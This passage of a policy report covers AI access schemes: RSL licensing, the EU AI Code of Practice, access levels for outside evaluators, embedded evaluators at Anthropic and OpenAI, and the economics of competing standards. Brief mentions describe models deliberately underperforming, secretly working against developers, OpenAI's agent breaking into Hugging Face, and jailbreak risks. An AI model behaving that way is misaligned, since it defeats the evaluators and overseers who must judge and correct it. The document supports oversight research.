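Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, is meant to make these declarations more precise. Its early supporters included Reddit, Yahoo, Medium, O'Reilly Media and the publisher People Inc. A robots.txt file can normally only admit or exclude a crawler. With RSL, a publisher adds a link to machine-readable licence terms, which can allow free use or require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawler visit, or a fee each time a model uses the material in an answer. The first full version of the standard, published in December 2025, also lets a site accept ordinary search engines while refusing AI uses.

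Suppose a cooking magazine wants Google to list its recipes but does not want a chatbot to repeat them. It can permit search indexing, forbid training and set a price for use in AI answers. A developer that agrees to these terms can take the licence automatically, without negotiating with each site separately.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that lets websites state their licensing terms in machine-readable form, cannot by itself make AI developers accept those terms. When it launched, no leading AI company had publicly committed to following it. Some companies that deliver web pages, such as Cloudflare and Akamai, support the standard and can partly enforce it by blocking crawlers they recognise, but crawlers disguised as ordinary visitors are harder to stop. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to respecting machine-readable reservations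 of rights, but signing is voluntary.

Copies on other websites are another problem for RSL. Popular lyrics appear on many pages that neither the songwriter nor the publisher controls, and the Munich court thought this repetition a likely cause of memorisation. Even if GEMA published a perfect RSL declaration on its own site, a crawler could still collect "Atemlos" from a fan page without one. RSL therefore suits a news site or forum that mostly publishes its own material better than it suits songs that thousands of people have already copied.

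## Access for outside evaluators and the EU Code of Practice

GEMA's lawyers used ChatGPT as any customer would to find out what it had memorised. Dangerous abilities are harder to test for, because a closed model's safeguards hide much of what it can do. Outside evaluators therefore need more access than customers get, and the developer usually decides how much to give them. The European Union has begun to set rules for this access, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

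### What evaluators need

Outside evaluators, like CAISI's testers, learn more from a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the trained refusals. The model's full reasoning, which developers usually hide from customers, may show that it deliberately underperformed. Fine-tuning the model helps evaluators find out what an attacker could get out of stolen weights.

Evaluators also need information and time. The developer's own test results and details of its safeguards help them find what its staff overlooked. They need time to design tests, fix mistakes and run the tests again. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and the UK's AISI had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Other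 evaluations last more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues combine the familiar black-box, grey-box and white-box distinction with the amount of information an evaluator receives:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
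| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal workings, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

A simple calculation shows how AL1 can mislead. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would ever answer a question with a particular dangerous instruction of 20 words. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of 0.7, it produces the whole instruction with a probability of

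0.7<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.0008

or about once in 1,250 answers. With black-box access, the evaluator can only keep asking. The chance that 100 attempts reveal nothing is

(1 − 0.0008)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.92

so the evaluator will most likely report that the model is safe. Yet if users asked the question a million times, the model would give the instruction about 800 times. The evaluator would need roughly 3,750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and limits on the number of requests may prevent that.

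With grey-box access, the evaluator can supply the 20-word instruction, read the probability the model gives to each word, and multiply those probabilities. This takes one pass through the model. The result is the minimum probability that the model produces the instruction, since it could also produce the same instruction in other words.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the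 Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories of the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. After release, they must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any visible reasoning. They must publish criteria for judging evaluators' applications and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith and publish what they find.

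The Code is less clear about how deep the access must be. It calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues note can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They believe these standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a developer could offer black-box access to a much more capable model and still claim to follow best practice. The Code would be stronger if it tied each level to a type of release, as their table does.

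Each signatory sets a security goal for its model weights that must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. The requirement lapses for a model once anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would then gain little, but open models are only months behind, so developers could quite quickly be released from protecting their older models.

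The copyright chapter deals mainly with how developers collect training data. Signatories may not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, must exclude known piracy sites and must obey robots.txt files. They must also reduce the risk of infringing outputs and give rights holders a way to complain. The chapter does not settle whether a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it.

The Act exempts providers of openly released models from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and business customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk or the licence is not genuinely free. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify as free, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

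The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can require access through an API or to the source code. European evaluators could therefore gain access without an invitation from the developer.

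### Access without handing over the weights

Developers have real reasons for caution. An evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities the model returns. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass secrets between them.

The British think tank RUSI brought together 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, to map such dangers. Hurel and colleagues sort them into seven categories:

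- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what an evaluator sees
- tampering with the model
- jailbreaks and other ways past its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The framework compares risks with six types of access, from sending ordinary requests to working with training data or the computers that run the model, and rates how serious each risk would be. The developer can then choose technical, procedural or contractual protections for the access a particular test needs. The framework assigns each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both. It follows principles from ordinary computer security. Evaluators should get only the access their work requires, and only for as long as they need it, while both sides should plan for a break-in.

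The developer could give the evaluator in the calculation above an interface that returns the probability of each word without releasing the weights. It could also issue an account that expires automatically, record every request and limit the test to one model. Charnock and colleagues describe similar arrangements for deeper access, including on-site rooms for reading confidential documents. More advanced methods would let evaluators analyse a model without seeing its confidential details, but these are still cumbersome. Secure enclaves, for example, require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

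Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms and access tiers, adopt shared security standards, and revise both as threats change. This could save weeks of negotiation before each test. But the framework mainly covers how to admit an evaluator safely, and a developer could still refuse to be examined. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models and excluded testing by government regulators.

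### Evaluators inside the companies

Even white-box access to a finished model may come too late. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and how it responds to warning signs, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

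For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman went further and promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them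 as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The table draws on the companies' and evaluators' announcements, some of them quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

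| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal information and tools, on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained versions; training data; monitoring systems | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
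| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their full reasoning; selected internal tests; safety documents | A report on released models only. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some of its findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

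OpenAI's evaluators can see things that outsiders almost never see, but they have much less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

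The rules for those conversations are the most worrying part. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these rules, an employee who has seen something alarming may well keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

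Evaluators won the right to explain what they were not allowed to see or publish. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Transluce will list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. METR can comment on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. These disclosures at least let readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

### How independent are they?

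Both companies choose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff, checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. Anthropic compares its METR team to bank inspectors, whose position is very different because the law obliges banks to let them in.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before Anthropic announced the terms, that the company could revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had made the commitment unilaterally, and a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise more easily than a bank can escape its regulator. OpenAI could simply let its evaluators' access lapse, since Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to continue in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator that wants its access renewed has a reason to avoid offending the developer,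 which was also the concern behind the neutral release board that researchers proposed in 2021.

Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social connections with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial ties are weaker. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR took no payment from Anthropic for a recent assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Goodfire is harder to classify because it is a company whose findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

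If there were more evaluators, each would be easier to replace, and developers would be less able to favour a friendly few. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. But if developers pay for most of the new evaluators, the profession will grow without becoming much more independent.

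### The redacted METR report

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what inside access can achieve and where the company's control still matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let the company veto publication, though it made no redactions.

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

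METR could publish this finding even though it concerned one of the most closely guarded parts of the business. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

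Cotra had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Unlike auditors, who can check a company's accounts against settled rules, researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. A report on that risk therefore depends heavily on its writers' judgement, and Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that others can challenge it and standards can develop. Her argument is strongest for test results and incident reports. It is weaker for details that would help a competitor build more powerful models faster, and Anthropic gave this concern as the reason for its redactions.

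Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's full report on AI research and development at the company. Anthropic's UK head, White, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

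Anthropic's stated reason does not justify refusing that request, since a committee that keeps the report secret would not help other developers. Members of Parliament may lack the expertise to assess the evidence, but they could ask a body such as AISI to examine it. Someone Anthropic had not chosen could then check METR's reasoning.

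## What makes one access scheme prevail

The nine cases so far differ in who decides and what they judge, such as a customer's nationality, a model's hacking ability or the songs in a training set.

| Case | Who decides | Test | What the user receives | How access ends; appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, sometimes with the US government | Role in critical software | A closed model through an API | Anthropic withdraws it; no outside appeal |
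| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity, purpose, account security | Fewer refusals; stronger models at the top | OpenAI suspends it; support staff cannot overrule |
| Biology tools | The tool's developer | Risk of the tool; legitimacy of the user | API access or, for some tools, a download | API access can end, a download cannot; NTI proposes no appeal |
| June export order | Commerce Department | Nationality | Nothing for foreigners; in practice, nothing for anyone | By letter, at once; a licence or a lawsuit |
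| US pre-release review | Government and developer | Secret cyber threshold for models; no published test for partners | Early use of a closed model | No published rule; no right to sue under the order |
| Defences against copying | Developers | Ownership, location, pattern of use | An API with the full reasoning hidden | Account ban; no known appeal against shared warnings |
| Open weights | The developer, once | None, or licence terms for large businesses | The weights | Practically never |
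| Copyright claims | Courts and rights holders | Permission for the works used | A licensed or restricted service | Court order or new contract; the developer can appeal |
| Outside evaluators | The developer; in the EU, also the Commission | Expertise, independence, security | Deeper access than customers get | The agreement lapses; some evaluators can publicise refusals |

None of the admission schemes gives a rejected user a clear route to an independent reviewer. Legion Legaltech sued over the export order, but suing to regain an account is slow and expensive. The schemes have also coexisted, although economists have good reason to expect that one standard will often drive out the others.

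### How standards compete

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) studies products that become more useful as more people own them. A telephone is worth more when more people have one. A popular computer attracts more software, so its owners benefit indirectly from each other. In the paper's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the product's value on its own and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have *y* users. Buyers have to choose before they know how large each network will be. If they all expect one seller to dominate, that seller will dominate because they will pay more for its product.

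Open-weight models benefit indirectly from having more users. The more people use Kimi K3, the more profitable it is for companies to host it and write software for it. Identity checks benefit much less from additional users. A security tester gains nothing directly when OpenAI verifies another tester, and may lose an advantage over a competitor.

Katz and Shapiro also find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with others, even when compatibility would benefit society as a whole. For access schemes, compatibility could mean Anthropic accepting a check that OpenAI had already made. A security firm that wants both companies' least restricted models has to apply to each. The theory suggests that a leading developer has a commercial reason to keep the checks separate, though it also has a sensible security reason not to rely on a competitor's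 judgement.

Having to apply for access again with a new provider is a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that such costs tie customers to their supplier, so firms compete hard for early customers, whom they can charge more later. For ordinary API use, these costs can be very low. According to Contrary Research (2026), OpenRouter gives developers one API for more than 500 models from over 80 providers and lets them switch instantly. An organisation with Daybreak Red access would have much more to repeat if it changed providers.

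The first users to leave an established standard bear most of the inconvenience, because few others are using the new one yet. A market can therefore stay with a standard that most of its users would gladly leave if the others did too.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that chance can decide which technology gets that early lead. In the model from Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), two kinds of adopter arrive in random order. Suppose half value technology A at 10 and B at 8, while the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose.

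At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises and falls like the score in a series of coin tosses. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs the two-point difference in taste, and every later adopter chooses A, even those who prefer B. With a different order of arrivals, B would have won. But if each new adopter made a technology less valuable to the next, a large lead would shrink and the two would share the market.

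Arthur concludes that the winning technology is not necessarily the better one and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may fail to displace it. His model only partly fits access schemes. It assumes that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody can manipulate their price, but Anthropic can change its admission rules overnight and a government can ban a model.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object to the theory more generally, arguing that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the problems that others attribute to networks. AI companies could, for example, agree to recognise the same outside check. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share warnings shows that competitors can cooperate on security, but their caution about antitrust law may delay useful contracts.

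### When one country's rules spread

A rule can also spread because companies want to sell where it applies. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rule comes from the European Union. A company that wants European customers must follow EU rules, and if running two versions of its business is too difficult or expensive, it follows them everywhere. Once it has paid to meet the stricter standard, it may lobby its own government to impose the same standard on domestic competitors.

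Bradford thinks a regulator needs more than a large market for its rules to prevail abroad. It must be able to enforce strict rules, and the people or products it regulates must not be able to escape them easily by moving elsewhere. It must also be hard for a company to act differently in each country. Bradford told the Revue Européenne du Droit that even when a company is technically able to make separate versions, it often makes only one because that is cheaper.

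By this reasoning, the EU's rules about a model itself should spread more easily than its rules about users. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability before a European release, the developer also knows about it when releasing the model elsewhere. Better security for the model's weights protects the same file that the developer uses to serve American customers. But a developer can easily open accounts in one country and refuse them in another, as OpenAI does with Daybreak.

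The effect is probably weaker for open-weight models. A developer that gives its weights away may have less European revenue to lose, and Europeans can download the files from elsewhere.

The June export order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut down its service for everyone because it could not separate them from other users. A rule's practical reach can therefore depend as much on a company's account system as on the rule's text. The case differs from the Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, because Commerce issued a direct legal order and Anthropic had no profitable way to comply.

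### A small model of adoption

The following simple model is only an illustration of how personal preference, popularity and law can interact. Users choose between scheme A, such as a closed model with identity checks, and scheme B, such as open weights. Their preferences are spread evenly between −1 (strongly for B) and 1 (strongly for A).

Let *x* be the share of users who choose A. Its lead over B is then *x* − (1 − *x*), or 2*x* − 1. The benefit of matching other users is *n*, and *m* is a legal push towards A, such as a rule that government contractors must use it. A user chooses A if their own preference plus *m* plus *n*(2*x* − 1) is above zero. This gives

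*x* = (1 + *m* + *n*(2*x* − 1)) / 2

If the formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, everyone chooses the same scheme.

Suppose there is no legal push and A starts with 55% of users. If *n* is 0.5, putting 0.55 into the right-hand side gives 52.5%, repeating the step gives about 51.3%, and the lead keeps shrinking until the market is evenly split. If *n* is 1.5, A's share rises to 57.5%, then about 61.3%, and eventually 100%. An even split is therefore stable when *n* is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1.

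| Benefit of matching others (*n*) | A's share with no legal push | A's share with a push of *m* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (users prefer to differ) | 50% | 57% |
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0% or 100%, depending on the early lead | 100% from a start above 30%; 0% from a start below 30% |

The effect of a legal push toward scheme A depends on *n*, the weight users give to others' choices. The same push raises A's share from 50% to 60% when *n* is 0, but to 100% when *n* is 0.8. When *n* is 1.5, the timing of the push matters more, because A would still lose if it had only a quarter of users when the push came. If everyone already used B, the size of the push, *m*, would have to exceed 0.5 before anyone switched to A.

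Nobody has measured *n* for AI access schemes, so the model cannot predict which will win. It also leaves out the developer, who may not offer both choices. It implies that a government wanting to steer a market with strong network effects should act early, when it probably knows least about which scheme is better.

### Legal force

The export order is the clearest case in which a government decided who could use a model, though its legal basis was doubtful. Legion Legaltech argued in its lawsuit that no statute could support the order and that the emergency-powers law exempts informational materials (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). But Anthropic had already obeyed the order, and an agency that acts faster than a court can decide access for weeks.

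Project Glasswing doesn't fit this explanation. Anthropic relied on its own judgement and its control of the model to withhold Mythos Preview and choose which software companies to invite. No law required it to withhold the model or specified which companies to include.

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, which Sam Altman announced as "bad news", is harder to classify. If the Center for American Progress is right that the company was responding to the export order, legal pressure can be strong before Congress passes any law, because developers act on what they expect officials to do.

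### Control of the computers

Whoever runs a model can change the terms for everyone who uses it. OpenAI could enforce its October security deadline for Daybreak members because every request passed through its own computers or those of a cloud company that had agreed to OpenAI's terms. This control makes schemes based on identity checks workable, but it doesn't explain why a developer chooses one over an invitation list.

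Kimi K3 is an exception. Once other companies had the weights and offered the model themselves, controlling its own computers no longer let Moonshot decide who could use the model.

Some control remained, however, because K3 is too large for most people's hardware. Many users depend on hosts, which governments can pressure. Besides liability rules for American hosts, US officials have considered a security advisory, according to Axios. An advisory would probably affect cautious American businesses more than determined attackers, who could rent computers abroad or run the model themselves.

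### Availability of a substitute

A developer's restrictions should matter less when customers can get a similar model elsewhere. The growth of Chinese open-weight models fits this prediction. US companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February to early July, peaking at 46%, according to Quartz (2026), which cites CNBC. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst said the Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a higher Bloomberg estimate and names DoorDash and Airbnb among the companies that have adopted Chinese models.

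These figures exaggerate the change in the wider market, because companies that use OpenRouter have already chosen a service for comparing and switching models. Ramp, which tracks business spending, has data on a broader group. Fortune (2026) reported in August that among Ramp customers that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated business purchases. Both sets of figures can be right if a small number of companies send very large amounts of work to cheap models.

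Substitutes can make it easier for a court to take a model away, even though they can also make it harder for a developer to keep users out. In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich court pointed to other providers' models when it refused to give OpenAI more time to comply.

Which scheme prevails also depends on the task. Cheap open models can replace a closed model for routine coding, but they might not satisfy a security company that wants the best available model for writing exploits. Price explains much of the movement on OpenRouter, while demand for Mythos depends more on capability.

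### The cost of compliance for small firms

Small companies do not pay proportionally less than large ones for a legal review or a secure computer. A scheme that cost every developer $1 million a year would take 5% of the revenue of a company earning $20 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $10 billion. Large developers may therefore accept an expensive scheme more readily than smaller competitors, and may even benefit from it.

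Managed access to biological tools fits this explanation, since the smaller organisations in NTI's case studies worried about its costs. Without outside funding, a small laboratory has good reason to publish its tool freely or keep it private, even if it agrees with NTI about the risks.

The US pre-release review fits much less well. It reportedly excludes open-weight models, so many small developers would avoid its direct costs. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some observers thought this would help companies trying to catch up, but smaller laboratories were still unhappy. Some feared that customers would come to see closed models as "government-approved" and prefer them. Companies that work with open weights also did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

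They worry more about reputation than about the cost of compliance. Katz and Shapiro mention that buyers may treat a large market share as a sign of quality, and a government review could send a similar signal. If so, small developers could lose customers because the review does not apply to them. Keeping the framework unpublished makes this worse. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes a complaint from more than 25 organisations that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories while everyone else "works blind". There is no public evidence yet that customers choose models based on whether they have been reviewed.

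### Buyers' need for predictable access

A business that builds a product on a model needs to know that the model will still be available next month. Legion Legaltech told the court that losing access to Anthropic's models was eroding its viability. Rasser argues that developers and customers can plan for a scheduled 30-day review and include its cost in their prices, but nobody can put an upper limit on the cost of sudden shutdowns. He also expects unpredictable American decisions to push buyers towards Chinese models.

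The argument is sensible, but the evidence for a large movement of this kind is weak. Chinese models had held more than 30% of US companies' OpenRouter traffic since February, four months before the shutdown. In the week of the shutdown, the four most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). The earlier rise in Chinese models' use was probably due mainly to price and quality.

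Days after the shutdown, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). But its dispute with Anthropic had begun months earlier, so it is a poor example of a customer looking for reliability.

The government's trusted-partner programme contradicts the explanation more directly. The Information suggests that companies are eager to join even though the rules are unclear. For now, a head start on a powerful model seems valuable enough for them to tolerate the uncertainty. They also risk little by applying, whereas a company whose main product depends on one model risks its business. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted-partner status, based on what a partner does.

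Rasser proposes a new agency with graduated responses. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while an emergency order would need a written finding within 30 days. Customers could then estimate how long a problem was likely to interrupt their work. But such predictability costs money. CAISI, which Rasser would use as the agency's technical core, has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. If it could not finish its reviews on time, a published deadline would be of little use to customers.

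### Must one scheme win?

Arthur defines two technologies as competing if adopting one tends to displace the other. Many of the access schemes in the table do not compete in this sense, because they govern different users and different rights. Anthropic can invite partners to use a model, give METR deeper access to it and follow the EU Code at the same time. A copyright holder may also demand a licence for the songs in the model's training data, whatever the other schemes allow.

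Ordinary customers can also use several schemes at once. A law firm might pay for Fable 5 to analyse contracts and use an open model for its website. Farrell and Klemperer expect variety to last more easily when people can choose a less common product without losing the benefits of the main network. Services like OpenRouter make this easier by offering open and closed models through the same interface. In the small model, *n* is probably well below 1 for these customers.

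Open weights and restricted access compete much more directly when two models have similar abilities. Once anyone can download a model that writes good exploits, limiting an equally capable closed model to invited users protects very little. Open models are generally only about four months behind closed ones, so a developer's restrictions on any one model may be temporary. Anthropic and OpenAI can still restrict access by moving their strictest checks to their newest models as older abilities become widely available.

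Temporary restrictions suit computer security, where defenders can use the delay to fix flaws. They suit biology less well, since a vaccine may take years. Copyright raises a different problem, because an old model can still contain a copy of a song. Restrictions for biology and copyright may need to last much longer, which is difficult if somebody has already published the weights.

Governments and developers also compete over who decides which users get access. The few American companies with leading closed models could benefit greatly from doing what the others do. If all but one submit to government review, the company that refuses will stand out to officials and perhaps to customers. Nearly all of them could therefore end up submitting to a review that is formally voluntary. The review would still not cover Moonshot or other developers who publish their weights.

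Several national systems could also coexist if governments recognised each other's security evaluations. Rasser proposes that allies do this first, then agree on common tests, and only later try to align their export controls. He would start with an existing network of ten governments. This is more realistic than waiting for one worldwide admission scheme, because governments can agree that a test was sound while disagreeing about who should be allowed to use the model.
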